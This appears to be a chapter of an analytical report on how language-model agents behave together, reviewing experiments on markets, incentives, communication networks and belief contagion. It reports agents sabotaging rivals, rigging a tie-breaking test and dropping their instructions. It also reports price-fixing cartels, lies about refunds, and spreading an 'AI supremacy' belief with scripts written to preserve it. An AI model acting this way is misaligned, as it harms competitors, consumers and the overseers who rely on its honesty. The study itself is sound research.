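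A more basic objection is that the ban on trading at a loss describes the traders, who turn down bad deals, whereas Gode and Sunder treat it as a budget that the market enforces. Gjerstad and Shachat argue in *Individual Rationality and Market Efficiency* that a market can stop buyers from spending money they do not have, but not from paying more than a good is worth to them, because the organisers don't know that value. Without the ban, random traders in the same auction do not reach efficient outcomes. Gjerstad and Shachat also found that prices varied about five times as much with random traders as with people.

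This objection seems right, and it narrows the result. The rules of a double auction can make up for a trader's lack of memory, learning and strategy, but not for a willingness to accept losses. The rules also affect how much the trader matters. *Zero-Intelligence Trading without Resampling* reports that learning raises efficiency sharply when old bids and asks stay in place, and slightly lowers it when each trade cancels them. Models and scaffolds interact in the same way.

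### Three copies of one model with incompatible goals

Language-model agents, unlike random traders, interpret their goals and make assumptions about what other agents want. Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (August 2026) describes what happened when such agents had goals that could not all be met.

Three agents running on the same Claude model had to convert the same Python program, each into a different programming language. Each agent worked on its own virtual machine, and the program was on a fourth. At first, none of the agents knew about the others. The researchers watched for four hours and repeated the experiment 120 times with each model.

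With every model, the agents quickly assumed the others were obstructing them on purpose and began to sabotage each other's work while protecting their own. Anthropic sorted the endings into four types: one agent won by force, all but one gave up, all agreed to a truce, or the conflict was still going on when time ran out.

The endings differed greatly between models. With Mythos 5, 98% of runs ended in a truce, while most runs with the older Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 ended by force or never settled. Runs with Opus 4.8 and the Mythos models mostly settled within two hours. The goals and environment were the same for every model, so these differences must come from the models. The goals probably explain why the conflicts started, but Anthropic does not report a comparison in which the three agents had compatible goals.

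Agents running on Mythos Preview and Mythos 5 often locked the others out before making peace, so a truce at the end of a run doesn't mean the run was peaceful. Anthropic concludes that more capable models are not necessarily better at cooperating and can take forceful action more quickly.

In several runs, the Mythos 5 agents settled the dispute by testing which language gave the fastest program. The agent working in Rust looked for criteria that would seem neutral but favour Rust. It won, and the other two accepted the result and dropped their original instructions. In effect, the agents had added a rule for choosing a winner to a game that had no way to settle the dispute. Nobody had authorised them to do this, and two of the three instructions went unfulfilled.

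### When every copy makes the same choice

Agents with the same kind of goal can also get in each other's way. In another of Anthropic's experiments, agents had to get jobs through a system with limited capacity and had no other way to coordinate. They soon flooded the system with automatic requests, sent 30 times per second. One run had 2.4 million requests and only 117 accepted jobs.

The flooding resembles a public-goods game. An extra request gives an agent a slightly better chance of getting its own job through, but the added congestion harms all the agents. These payoffs explain why flooding is tempting, but not why all the agents did it so quickly. Anthropic's explanation is that agents with the same model and similar instructions tend to do the same thing, even when they have many options. In one test, 18 of 30 agents chose exactly the same name for a code branch.

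Agents did badly for a similar reason in a repeated prisoner's dilemma, a game with the same conflict between individual and joint payoffs. They could talk to each other, but they all settled on the same strategy and defected at the same time, which sharply lowered their rewards. In a group of people, some would probably have kept cooperating for longer. Anthropic suggests that a central forum for agreeing on common practices could help, depending on the agents' instructions and the model's tendency to collaborate.

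### Failures without a conflict of interest

Payoffs cannot explain every failure, because agents that share a goal also fail. Anthropic had groups of four agents choose between two options, such as two candidates for a job. The facts that all four agents knew pointed to the wrong option, while facts that only individual agents knew pointed to the right one. None of the agents gained from hiding anything. Groups running on Mythos 5 chose correctly about 85% of the time, compared with 17% to 36% for groups running on the other models. A single agent with all the facts chose correctly almost every time. The groups went wrong because members did not share what they knew or did not press it when the others seemed to agree.

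In a related test, one agent received reports from four sources, one of which sometimes lied. The agent did not know that any source might be unreliable, but could have worked this out from contradictions between the reports. As the lies became more frequent, Mythos 5's accuracy in choosing routes stayed near 85%, while the Sonnet models' accuracy fell to 62%.

Larger groups had to build a fantasy game together over 12 hours. Anthropic tried telling the agents to form teams, assigning the teams itself, and making one agent the chief executive. These instructions made little difference, and all the games were bad. The choice of model had a clearer effect on how the agents worked. With 80 agents, those on Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 proposed 876 and 980 changes to the shared code but completed few of them. Agents on Opus 4.8 and Mythos Preview completed most of theirs, mainly by avoiding each other's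 files. Only agents on Sonnet 5 both shared files and completed most of their changes.

Common goals worked better when the agents did not depend on each other's work. A group of 45 Mythos Preview agents with a shared forum found 266 security flaws in 15 open-source projects, while agents that searched separately found 21. But the group used about four times as much computation, and about half of the flaws it found were in places where the separate agents had not been told to look. In the core code that both searched, the two methods used similar amounts of computation per flaw.

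### Sellers that match prices

Anthropic also tested agents in a market where sellers compete on price. Between three and eight agents bought the same product at the same wholesale price, and each had the goal of maximising its own profit. Game theory predicts that if such sellers compete only once, prices will end up close to cost, because any seller that charges well above cost gives the others a reason to undercut it. If they compete repeatedly, each seller may avoid cutting its price because it expects the others to respond with cuts of their own.

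The agents began to collude almost immediately when they had a private channel. One wrote in the first round that "a price war just burns everyone's margin", and by the third round the agents had explicitly agreed on minimum prices. After the researchers removed all direct channels, the agents still matched each other's prices to the penny, using a public board that listed them.

The agents still had a reason to collude after the channel was removed, and the public board still let each agent see and respond to the others' prices. But matching prices are weaker evidence of collusion than an explicit agreement, because sellers of identical goods also end up with the same price when they compete hard. The difference is that colluding sellers keep the price well above cost. Anthropic describes the behaviour as collusion but reports neither the price levels nor the number of runs, so it is hard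 to judge how much the agents gained.

### A rule in a prompt and a rule with fines

A designer who wants to prevent collusion can tell the agents not to collude, or make collusion unprofitable. *Institutional AI* (Bracale Syrnikov, Pierucci and colleagues, 2026) compared the two approaches in a *Cournot market*, where firms choose how much to produce and the total output determines the price. Each market had two firms, run by AI agents, and two products.

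The market is modeled on an earlier experiment, and the firms' potential gains can be calculated from its settings. Each product's price starts at $100 and falls by 50 cents for every unit of it that the firms produce. One firm can make product A for $40 a unit and product B for $50, and the other firm has the opposite costs. In equilibrium, each firm makes about 47 units of its cheaper product and 27 of the other, and earns about $1,444 per round. If each firm makes only its cheaper product, each can earn $1,800 per round by producing 60 units.

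Dividing the market in this way is not an equilibrium if the firms play only once, because either firm could earn another $200 by selling 20 units of its rival's product. Over many rounds, however, the rival may respond by doing the same, so both firms may prefer to sell only their own products.

Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues ran the market 90 times under each of three conditions:

- *No rule*: the agents had instructions to maximise long-run profit.
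- *Prompt only*: the agents also received a notice that prohibited collusion, dividing the market and restricting output. It warned that someone might monitor their decisions but set no penalty.
- *Penalties*: a program monitored output for signs of market division. It could issue a warning, then fines of 35%, 75% or 100% of a round's profit, and finally a suspension. Every round, the agents received a notice with their own status and their rival's, and firms that diversified could regain good standing.

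The researchers scored collusion from 0 to 4, based on how far each firm specialised in one product and how far one firm dominated each product, compared with the equilibrium. The table shows average scores for the three models that played against copies of themselves, then the results for all six pairings, three of which combined two different models.

| | Grok-4 Fast | GPT-5 Mini | Gemini 2.5 Flash | All six pairings | Runs with severe collusion (all pairings) |
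|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No rule | 3.2 | 2.9 | 2.8 | 3.1 | 50% |
| Prompt only | 2.4 | 3.6 | 2.7 | 3.0 | 44% |
| Penalties | 1.5 | 2.1 | 1.9 | 1.8 | 6% |

Penalties reduced the score in every pairing. The prompt made almost no difference on average, although it seems to have helped with Grok-4 Fast and made things worse with GPT-5 Mini. Each figure comes from only 15 runs, and scores varied by about one point from run to run, so part of the difference may be chance. Pairing different models did not reliably prevent collusion either.

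The researchers explain the effect of penalties with a simple condition:

p × S ≥ Δπ

Here p is the probability that the system detects collusion and penalises it, S is the size of the penalty, and Δπ is the extra profit from colluding, which is about $356 per round in this market. As a rough calculation for one round, a 35% fine on a profit of $1,800 is $630, so it deters collusion if the firm expects to pay it at least 57% of the time. A 75% fine lowers that threshold to 26%. The prompt-only rule sets S at zero, so it can work only if the rule itself influences the model's choices.

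The threat of penalties alone was rarely enough. The system took action in 81 of the 90 runs, issuing 303 warnings, 427 fines and 12 suspensions. On average, the first penalty took effect around the fifth round. Many agents probably changed their behavior only after being warned or fined.

The study does not isolate the effect of the fines, because the notices also changed. Each round, the agents received notices on how they were doing, with advice to "diversify across commodities", and some agents may simply have followed this advice. A version with the same notices but no fines would separate the two effects. The researchers had also tuned the penalties in earlier runs to reduce severe collusion, whereas the prohibition was a single fixed text, so a better prompt might have reduced collusion more.

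The researchers scored collusion by much the same patterns that the program penalised, so agents could have lowered their scores by learning to avoid those patterns while keeping prices high in some other way. Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues acknowledge that agents might game fixed thresholds. Total profits did fall by about 16% compared with the market without rules, but the fines account for part of that drop.

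Rules in prompts sometimes work, as Cursor's ban on certain libraries did. The agents could obey that ban and still complete their assigned goal, whereas the rule in the Cournot market conflicted with the agents' instructions to maximise profit.

### The incentive that the agent perceives

An incentive affects what an agent does only if the agent knows about it. The random traders could ignore payoffs because the auction worked without any strategy on their part. For an agent that runs on a language model, a score or fine has to appear somewhere in its instructions, messages or observations. (A score can also shape the model through later training, but that changes the model and not the agent's present situation.)

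Agents can therefore perceive a different incentive from the one designers intend. The retailer in the earlier example wants its customers back. If it tells the sending worker that it scores emails sent, the worker may conclude that every email counts, including those to people who have opted out. If the retailer never tells the worker about the score, the score gives the worker no reason to do anything.

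Beliefs about enforcement matter in the same way. Suppose that the public-goods game always fines free-riders 9 units, but an agent believes that the system catches them only 80% of the time. The agent expects to lose 7.2 units by free-riding and 8 by contributing, so it keeps its units even though the designer has made contributing the dominant strategy. An agent may also obey a rule because it wrongly expects a fine.

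The agents with incompatible programming goals had a similar problem. Their instructions named a language, but people who want software converted usually also want it to keep working, without damage to a colleague's project. Anthropic compares this to a request for new shoes, which implies a size and a budget even if it mentions neither. Taken literally, the instructions create a contest that only one agent can win, but an agent that considers the unstated wishes has a reason to stop and ask a human.

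An agent that acts against its payoffs may have misunderstood them, or it may have understood them but given more weight to something else, such as a persona. Researchers can tell these cases apart by changing what the agent is told about the payoffs without changing the payoffs. If its behaviour changes, its beliefs were at least part of the cause. The distinction matters for the Hugging Face incident, where some agents had mistaken beliefs about scoring. It also affects the remedy, since increasing a fine will do little if the agent does not know about it.

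## Who sees and hears whom

What an agent knows about its situation depends partly on which other agents it can see and hear. It can affect other agents, observe them or exchange messages with them. At first, the prices set by Anthropic's price-matching sellers affected one another's sales, and the sellers could see the public board and exchange messages on a private channel. Removing the channel stopped the messages, but the sellers could still see the board and affect one another's sales.

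A designer can usually change what agents can observe and whom they can message more easily than who acts on whom, which the market or the task often fixes.

### Ten agents that could only watch

Ilami and Heydari (2026), in *Steering Emergent Behavior in Multi-Agent LLM Systems via Information Networks*, varied only what agents could observe. In each episode, ten identical agents played a game for 20 rounds and could not send messages. By default, each agent saw only its own history and an anonymous summary of the previous round, such as the total in a common pool. After the first round, the researchers added one-way links, each letting one agent see another's past actions but not its payoffs. Ten agents can have up to 90 such links. The study covered 1,080 episodes of six games, with 12 episodes for each combination of game and setting.

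In three of the games, what attracts an individual agent is broadly good for the group:

- *Unknown option*: an agent can take a safe reward of 10 or pay 8 to try an option that turns out to be worth 24 to everyone who tries it.
- *Guessing*: each agent picks a number from 0 to 50, and the numbers should add up to a hidden target.
- *Stag hunt*: each agent earns 20 if all ten hunt a stag, but a stag hunter earns nothing if anyone drops out. Hunting a hare always pays 12.

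In the other three, individual and group interests conflict:

- *Public goods*: each token that an agent contributes returns half a token to that agent and five to the group as a whole.
- *Threshold*: contributions earn nothing until they reach 800 tokens in total. After that, the group receives 400 tokens every round.
- *Crowded bar*: going to a bar pays 10 if fewer than seven agents go and costs 2 otherwise. Staying at home pays 1.

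The table shows the group's total payoff, with early rounds counting slightly more than late ones. In the guessing game, the score is minus the distance from the target. The last column gives the rank correlation between the score and the number of links, across seven link counts from 0 to 90.

| Game | No links | All 90 links | Correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unknown option | 1,823 | 2,031 | +0.89 |
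| Guessing | −8,640 | −5,665 | +0.35 |
| Stag hunt | 2,082 | 2,408 | +0.06 |
| Public goods | 9,299 | 5,514 | −0.60 |
| Threshold | 3,628 | 2,793 | −0.24 |
| Crowded bar | 192 | 125 | −0.54 |

More observation tended to help or do no harm in the first three games and to hurt in the last three. Only the stag hunt showed no significant trend, because the agents coordinated well even without links. In the public-goods game, contributions fell sharply, from roughly 66% of the agents' tokens without links to 29% with all 90 links. These percentages are calculated from the game's scores, which would be about 12,800 if every agent always contributed everything and about 2,600 if none ever contributed.

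The evidence for a general rule is weaker than the evidence within each game. With three games on each side, a perfect split would happen by chance one time in 20. It is also doubtful that the threshold game belongs in its group, since observation could help agents to reach the threshold as well as spread free-riding. Its score fell to 3,057 at 40 links, rose to 3,572 at 70 and then dropped to its lowest point at 90. The researchers had also adjusted the payoffs in pilot runs so that information could make a difference, so the effects may be larger than in a typical game.

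### The arrangement of links

Ilami and Heydari then kept the number of links at 40 and changed who observed whom. They compared a network with a few highly connected hubs, one in which every agent had the same number of links, a well-mixed one, and a "barbell" of two tight clusters joined by a bridge.

The arrangement made little difference in the first three games. In the other three, the hub network did best and the barbell did worst, scoring 30% below the hub network in the public-goods game, 33% below in the bar game and 13% below in the threshold game. In the threshold game, the barbell practically tied with the network of equal links. Studies of cooperation in human networks would suggest the opposite, since clusters in those networks can protect cooperators.

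The researchers suggest that bad habits take hold inside each cluster because the bridge carries too little information from the rest of the group. This is not fully convincing, because every agent, whatever its links, saw how much the whole group had contributed each round. An agent in a barbell could, however, see individual contributions mainly from its own cluster. The barbell also differs from the other networks in several ways, so the experiment cannot show which difference caused the harm.

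### The imitation equation

Ilami and Heydari describe the effect of observation with a standard equation for imitation on a network:

a(t+1) = ηθ**1** + [(1 − η − κ)I + κM] a(t)

Here a(t) is the list of all agents' actions in round t. For a single agent, the equation makes the next action a weighted average of three things:

- The target θ, towards which feedback from the game pulls every agent. Its weight is η, the feedback strength. (The **1** is a column of ones, which applies the same target to everyone.)
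- The agent's own last action, with weight 1 − η − κ. The identity matrix I picks out this action.
- The average last action of the agents it observes, with weight κ, the imitation strength. The matrix M records who observes whom and takes the averages.

Suppose two agents observe each other and contribute 10 and 0 tokens. Imitation strength is 0.4 and there is no feedback, so each agent gives a weight of 0.6 to its own last action and 0.4 to the other's. The first agent moves to 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 0 = 6, and the second to 0.6 × 0 + 0.4 × 10 = 4. In the next round they move to 5.2 and 4.8. The gap shrinks from 10 to 2 to 0.4, but the average stays at 5.

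Imitation alone therefore can't explain why contributions fell, because it pulls low contributors up as much as it pulls high contributors down. Adding feedback does not solve the problem, because if every agent is observed equally, the average in the next round is η × θ + (1 − η) × the current average, which does not depend on κ. The equation predicts the same average contribution with all 90 links as with none, provided the target and the feedback strength stay the same.

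The average contribution can change if some agents are more visible than others. If the first agent observes the second but the second does not observe the first, the first agent's contribution falls from 10 to 6 to 3.6 while the second's stays at 0. But contributions would rise if the more visible agent were the generous one, and random links do not favour either kind. With all 90 links, contributions were far lower than with no links, even though every agent was equally visible.

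Something else must have lowered contributions. The agents may have copied low contributions more readily than high ones, or seeing others keep their tokens may have drawn their attention to the advantage of free-riding. Ilami and Heydari call their equation a "linear caricature" and leave it to experiments to determine the direction of the spread.

They did find direct evidence of copying in the public-goods game. For each extra token an agent's observed peers had contributed on average, the agent's next change in contribution was 0.38 tokens higher. Agents that it could not see had almost no effect. In the bar game, agents moved away from what their observed peers had done, which makes sense when the aim is to avoid a crowd. A single figure for each game cannot show whether agents copy selfish peers more than generous ones, so it would be useful to measure the two responses separately.

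All of these agents ran on Qwen2.5-7B, a small model, and stronger models may respond differently. Hashemi, Ji and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Multi-Agent Systems Are Vulnerable to Herding and Runaway Cascades*, tested how observing others' choices affects agents running on 13 models. Agents took turns reading lyrics from a set of 48 unfamiliar songs and deciding which to recommend. Some could see how many recommendations each song already had. Seeing these counts changed the recommendations with every model, but models that do not reason before answering moved 2.4 to 3.2 times as far from their independent choices as reasoning models did. More capable models were generally less affected. Ilami and Heydari's results with a small model may therefore overstate the effect of observation, although choosing songs, unlike playing their games, involves no conflict of interest.

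### What messages add

Messages can carry reasons and promises as well as information about past actions. *Communication Enables Cooperation in LLM Agents* (2025) found that brief, non-binding messages raised cooperation in a stag hunt from 0% to 96.7%. A promise to hunt the stag is believable because an agent that expects the others to join in has no reason to break it. A promise to contribute in a public-goods game is less believable because an agent does better by breaking it. Ilami and Heydari's agents did well in their stag hunt without messages, so the size of the gain must depend on the model and the set-up.

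Conversation can also make agents conform. In *MAEBE*, Erisken, Gothard and colleagues (2025) had six models, including Claude 3.5 Haiku and GPT-4o-mini, rate their agreement with 90 moral statements from 1 to 7. Many of the statements were about whether harming someone is right if it prevents greater harm. The agents answered alone and then in groups of six, which discussed each statement for four rounds in a shared chat. Most groups converged on one answer, sometimes a more extreme one than the same model gave alone. The prompt's wording could not account for the difference, because both conditions used the same prompt, which told even the lone agents that they belonged to a group.

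An AI judge then sorted the agents' reasons. In groups running on a single model, it attributed 62.8% of the relevant responses to peer pressure for Claude, 42.7% for Llama, 24.8% for GPT and 0.2% for Gemini. These figures describe what the agents wrote, and an agent may follow the group without saying so. The researchers also invited agents to change their answer if another agent had a stronger argument, and chose prompt wording that led most groups to converge. The experiment therefore shows that models explain their agreement differently, but it is weaker evidence of how much they conform when nobody asks them to consider other views.

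In another arrangement, a supervisor spoke to each agent separately and summarised what the others had said. When the researchers told the supervisor to argue agents out of their first answers, the share of peer-pressure reasons rose from 28.5% to 43.9%. Agents rarely showed deference to the supervisor itself, but everything they knew about their peers came through it, so the apparent group pressure may have been the supervisor's influence. An agent at the centre of a communication structure can change what the others believe the group thinks.

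Agents' opinions can depend on how their contacts are grouped into meetings, as well as on who hears whom and how often. In *Same Contacts, Different Rooms*, Gu, Cao and Zhu (2026) varied only this grouping and kept the number of contacts between each pair of agents fixed. At each meeting, the agents read the arguments of everyone present and said whether they supported a motion. Merging three-person meetings into five-person ones typically changed the group's support by 4.4 percentage points, compared with 2.6 for reshuffling the three-person meetings. The larger meetings also moved opinion towards the initial majority with all six models, by 1.7 points on average. The models were small, and the experiment measured only their immediate response.

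Agents may not use a channel they are given. In *Frontier LLM Agents Voluntarily Communicate (Similar to Human Social Learning)*, Eichhorn, Schirmer and colleagues (2026) gave groups of five agents the same mathematical functions to work out from limited data. Each agent's score depended only on its own predictions. The prompt mentioned a message board but did not tell the agents to use it. GPT-6 Astra agents posted about 35 messages per run and Google's Argon 4 agents about 29, while Claude Haiku 5.5, Sonnet 5.5 and Opus 5.5 agents posted none. The board raised Argon 4's score from 0.629 to 0.943, where 1 is perfect, but most models gained little or nothing.

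Some agents also communicated when there was no board. They found a note from a fictitious agent in a shared folder and replied there, although their instructions had not mentioned the folder or any other agents. A system's communication structure therefore includes any place where one agent can write and another can read, even if the designer meant it only for storage.

### How bad behaviour spreads and how to stop it

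Papadopoulos, Shah and colleagues (2026), in *Mind Viruses*, studied ideas that prompt agents to spread them after adopting them. In one experiment, six agents worked on a shared coding project, and one had instructions to spread a belief by messaging the others. Some beliefs were mostly harmless, such as a love of whales, while others were harmful, such as the view that AI should dominate humans. The researchers used an AI model to write many versions of these instructions and kept improving the ones that spread best. They counted another agent as infected only if its memory file clearly promoted the belief at the end.

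The belief in AI supremacy spread among agents running on DeepSeek V3.2, Qwen 3.5 32B and Gemini 3 Flash, but not among those on Claude Sonnet 4.6, Claude Haiku 4.5 or GPT-5.4. Harmless beliefs generally spread more easily. In some runs, Gemini agents that had adopted the belief in AI supremacy stopped their work and wrote scripts to preserve the belief, although seriously harmful actions were rare.

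The communication structure also mattered. When the first agent could message only one other agent, beliefs usually failed to spread beyond that agent. The models were the same in both arrangements, so the difference came from the system. The difference may be exaggerated, however, because the researchers developed the instructions in teams where the first agent could reach everyone.

A second experiment tracked instructions as they passed along a chain of agents that met in pairs. Each agent lost its conversation history after a meeting, so the instructions could survive only in files. If an infected agent passes them on in a share p of its meetings, they will tend to spread when each infected agent meets more than 1/p others. In tests where the instructions told agents to carry out some action, such as running an unknown program, p was 55% if the infected agent had saved them in a file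 that loads automatically into its system prompt, so two meetings per agent would be enough. If they were in an ordinary file, which agents often overlooked or did not act on, p was only 17%, and six meetings would be needed. The choice to let agents edit their own standing instructions therefore has a large effect on spread.

A short warning about self-spreading ideas was enough to make agents almost completely immune to them, even after the researchers tried to develop new versions that could get past the warning. Some warned agents also persuaded infected ones to delete the instructions. The warning may have worked better than the ban on collusion in the Cournot market because agents lost nothing by ignoring a strange message.

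Agents with work to do were also less likely to pass the instructions on, mostly because they got distracted. In a simulated social network, the same method of improving the messages did not produce a message that spread well. Papadopoulos and colleagues conclude that the threat is real but currently limited. They designed their messages to spread, so their infection rates do not measure how often such messages would arise on their own.

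Warning agents early is probably better than waiting for a problem. *Coherence-Driven Belief Formation and Population Dynamics of Contagion in LLM Agents* (2026) found that preventing a belief was easier than removing it once established, and that giving agents a simple prior belief could protect them. It also found that beliefs spread further on clustered networks, which may be relevant to the barbell's poor results.

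Agents can also become more anti-social when none of the agents they meet is malicious. Chang, Luss and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Misalignment Contagion by Steering with Implicit Traits*, had groups of three agents talk and play games in which individual and group interests conflict. The agents answered questions about their character before and after. When all three had ordinary instructions, those on Llama 3.3 and DeepSeek V3.2 became more anti-social on most measures. Replacing the other two players with a benevolent one and a malicious one increased this shift. Llama's agreement with manipulative ("Machiavellian") statements rose by 36 percentage points in the mixed groups, compared with a statistically insignificant 6 points in the ordinary groups. Agents on gpt-oss-120b changed little in either case, and those on Qwen2.5 mostly became less anti-social. The change in a mixed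 group therefore combines the effect of the other players with the effect of playing the game.

### Why similar neighbours do not prove influence

An investigator reading the logs of a large system may find that agents that message each other tend to break the same rules. The behaviour may have spread through the messages, but there are other explanations. Shalizi and Thomas (2010), in *Homophily and Contagion Are Generically Confounded in Observational Social Network Studies*, showed that data on a social network usually cannot separate influence from *homophily*, the tendency of similar individuals to form links. *Challenges to estimating contagion effects from observational data* (2017) describes a related problem, in which linked people also share surroundings that affect them.

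Both problems are severe when all agents run on one model. The agents are similar from the start, and those that work together often have the same files and instructions. If an error message tends to make the model bypass a safeguard, every agent that sees the message may do so without any influence from the others. The order of events can also mislead, because an agent that reaches the error an hour after its neighbour will look as if it copied the neighbour.

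Agents can agree at a high rate without influencing one another. When 18 of Anthropic's 30 agents chose the same name for a code branch, at least 35% of all pairs matched. An investigator who drew links between those agents at random would find about that much agreement between neighbours. *Artificial Hivemind* (2025) reports that models often repeat themselves when they answer the same open-ended question several times. Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026) argue in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* that much of this similarity comes from answering the same prompt, although some remains after allowing for that. The dispute makes little difference to the investigator, because neighbouring agents often share both the model and the prompt.

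Comparing linked agents with unlinked ones controls for the shared model, but not for shared files or tasks. Ilami and Heydari assigned links at random, which controls for all three, so their evidence of copying is stronger than a correlation in ordinary logs. Hashemi and colleagues instead measured the model's existing song preferences by running one population in which agents could not see any recommendations. They also ran eight separate populations for each way of showing the counts. Different songs became popular in different populations, which shared preferences could not explain.

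Even a comparison with isolated agents can overstate the effect of interaction, because agents that talk to each other also write more text. In *Social Interaction Breaks Replicate Independence in Controlled-Clone LLM Agents*, Zheng, Luo and Luu (2026) gave copies of one model a personality questionnaire before and after 30 rounds of discussion about a budget. Summed over five traits, their answers changed by about 0.9 points more than those of copies that had the same briefing but no discussion. Copies that wrote a similar amount of text alone showed about three quarters of this extra change, and the remaining difference was small enough to be due to chance.

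Agents that influence one another are not independent observations, so Zheng and colleagues count each group of eight as one. If all eight agents break a rule after talking to each other, the rest may only have followed one of them.

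## What the model itself contributes

Eight agents may also break the same rule because they all run on a model that tends to break it regardless of what the other agents do. *Cooperate or Collapse* (Piatti, Jin and colleagues, 2024) reports an early experiment that kept the system fixed and changed only the model. In its simulation, GovSim, agents shared a resource such as a fishery, which recovered only if they left enough of it. With most models, the agents used up the resource, but with the strongest models of the time, they sometimes preserved it.

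Those models are long out of date, but newer ones also differ, as they did in Anthropic's experiment with incompatible programming goals.

### Personas against payoffs

If models respond differently to the same payoffs, payoffs alone cannot predict what agents will do. Manoranjan and Gaikwad (2026), in *When Identity Overrides Incentives*, tested this with a game for four agents: an industrialist, a government, an environmental activist and a citizen. Each agent chose between two actions without seeing the others' choices. The industrialist could pollute or produce cleanly, the government could regulate or not, the activist could campaign or not, and the citizen could buy cheap products or green ones. A table listed each agent's payoff for each of the 16 possible combinations.

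The researchers built 53 scenarios. In 41 "green" scenarios, it was a Nash equilibrium for all four agents to choose the environmental action. In one, for example, a global carbon tax made pollution unprofitable. In the other 12 scenarios, the equilibrium was a "tragedy of the commons", in which the industrialist pollutes and none of the others acts against it. In one of these, a trade embargo had cut off the parts needed for clean production, and polluting was seven times as profitable as usual.

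Some agents received a persona describing their identity and motives. The others had only a role label, such as "Activist", and an instruction to act strategically. Agents either saw the full payoff table or had to work out the incentives from the story. Four small models played every scenario five times under each of the four combinations.

In the tragedy scenarios, agents with personas almost never reached the equilibrium, even when they could see the payoffs. Removing the personas changed the outcome only for the two Qwen models, and only when the payoffs were visible. The table shows how often agents without personas reached an equilibrium.

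| Model | Tragedy, payoffs shown | Green, payoffs hidden | Green, payoffs shown |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-32B | 90% | 96.1% | 16.6% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 65% | 95.6% | 52.7% |
| Mistral-7B | 0% | 98.0% | 50.2% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0% | 97.6% | 93.2% |

In the tragedy scenarios, showing the payoffs had almost no effect while the personas were present. The rise to 90% occurred only with a Qwen model, no persona and visible payoffs.

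Llama and Mistral agents may have responded to their payoffs despite the 0% rates, because a run counts as an equilibrium only if all four agents' choices together form one. If each agent independently followed its payoffs 80% of the time, the group would reach the tragedy equilibrium in only 41% of runs (0.8⁴). A single activist that always campaigns would reduce the rate to zero, and the label "Activist" may be enough to make an agent campaign.

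The green scenarios also cast doubt on the 90%. If seeing the payoffs had made the Qwen2.5-32B agents maximise them, the agents should have done well in the green scenarios too, but their rate there fell from 96.1% to 16.6%. Perhaps the numbers and the instruction to act strategically made them choose whatever looked selfish. They may also have misread the table of 64 payoffs, which Manoranjan and Gaikwad acknowledge may have been too much for the models to process. Either way, the Qwen agents may have reached the tragedy equilibrium without following their payoffs.

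### A poor forecast but a useful lever

Game theory predicts a tragedy in the 12 tragedy scenarios, but that prediction was almost always wrong when the agents had personas.

The designer of such a system still has a great deal of influence. Adding a few sentences about each agent's identity reduced the share of runs in which the Qwen2.5-32B agents reached the tragedy equilibrium from 90% to almost zero. These role prompts are part of the system's design, but their effect depends on what the model has learned about how activists and industrialists behave.

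The exact wording of the personas matters too. The researchers tried seven versions with the payoffs unchanged, and the average scenario produced between 2.2 and 2.4 different kinds of outcome, depending on the model. A designer therefore has to test a persona with the model that will use it. The problem is bigger for anyone using such agents to forecast the effects of a climate policy, because the personas may produce a green outcome whatever the policy's incentives are.

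These results come from small models that played each game once. The agents in the Cournot market ran on stronger models and played many rounds, and they colluded less when they faced fines. Payoffs may therefore matter more when agents can see the consequences, but no experiment has yet tested the same personas in both single-round and repeated games.

### Cartels among vending machines

Andon Labs, which tests AI systems for safety, gives stronger models a much longer task in *Vending-Bench 2*. An agent starts with $500 and runs a simulated vending-machine business for a year. It has to find suppliers, bargain with them by email, manage its stock and set prices, and its score is its final bank balance. Andon Labs also runs Vending-Bench Arena, a version in which several agents run competing machines at the same location and can email and trade with one another.

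Customers in the Arena almost always choose the cheapest products, according to Andon Labs' *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench* (2026). This gives the agents a reason to agree on higher prices, as Anthropic's competing sellers did. Opus 4.8 raised its main drink prices by about 34% after one such agreement. It also threatened a price war against rivals that undercut the agreed prices.

Whether agents use an opportunity to collude depends heavily on the model. Andon Labs' *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench* (2026) describes five games between agents running on Claude Fable 5, Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5. Fable 5 proposed every cartel, Opus 4.8 accepted invitations, and GPT-5.5 never did. All three had the same goal and could send the same kinds of email, so neither factor can explain the difference.

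The three agents faced slightly different situations because each had different rivals. For example, Opus 4.8 received cartel proposals from Fable 5, while none of Fable 5's rivals made any. Fable 5 also sent about six times as many emails to other agents as Opus 4.8 did, which gave it more chances to propose a cartel. The higher volume does not fully explain the difference, because Fable 5's rate of emails about coordination was still more than double Opus 4.8's after Andon Labs adjusted for the total number of emails.

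In a separate set of business simulations, Fable 5 formed cartels in 9 of 12 runs and Opus 4.8 in 4 of 12. If the two models were equally likely to form cartels, a gap at least this large would occur by chance about one time in ten.

Later models also differ. Andon Labs' *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (2026) reports that Opus 5 proposed or joined cartels in all six of its Arena games, while its successor, Opus 5.5, never took part in one. Opus 5.5 played four games against two other models that did not collude either, so it may have had fewer invitations. But it considered colluding about thirty times and rejected the idea each time, so lack of opportunity cannot be the only reason it stayed out of cartels.

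Not every GPT model refuses as GPT-5.5 did. In a game against Opus 5 and Kimi K3, GPT-5.6 Sol suggested a minimum price and soon sold below it, according to Vending Times' *AI models collude, break deals in simulated vending competition* (2026).

### The training that Anthropic left out

Anthropic has linked some of the behaviour in Vending-Bench to one part of a model's training. Claude Opus 4.6, Opus 4.7 and Mythos Preview had all formed cartels, lied about paying refunds and used their control of supplies to dictate a competitor's prices. According to the *System Card* (2026) for Opus 4.8, a report on the model's abilities and safety, Anthropic had trained Opus 4.7 in business skills and in resisting adversarial agents. Anthropic found that this training had "inadvertently contributed to misaligned behavior including dishonesty" and removed it for Opus 4.8.

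The table compares the two models. The balances come from single-player games, in which a model can use either of two levels of reasoning effort.

| | Opus 4.7 | Opus 4.8 |
|---|---|---|
| Business and adversarial training | Yes | No |
| Deception and power-seeking | Yes | None found |
| Price-fixing | Yes | Yes, but less often |
| Final balance, high effort | $7,971 | $5,787 |
| Final balance, maximum effort | $10,937 | $2,992 |

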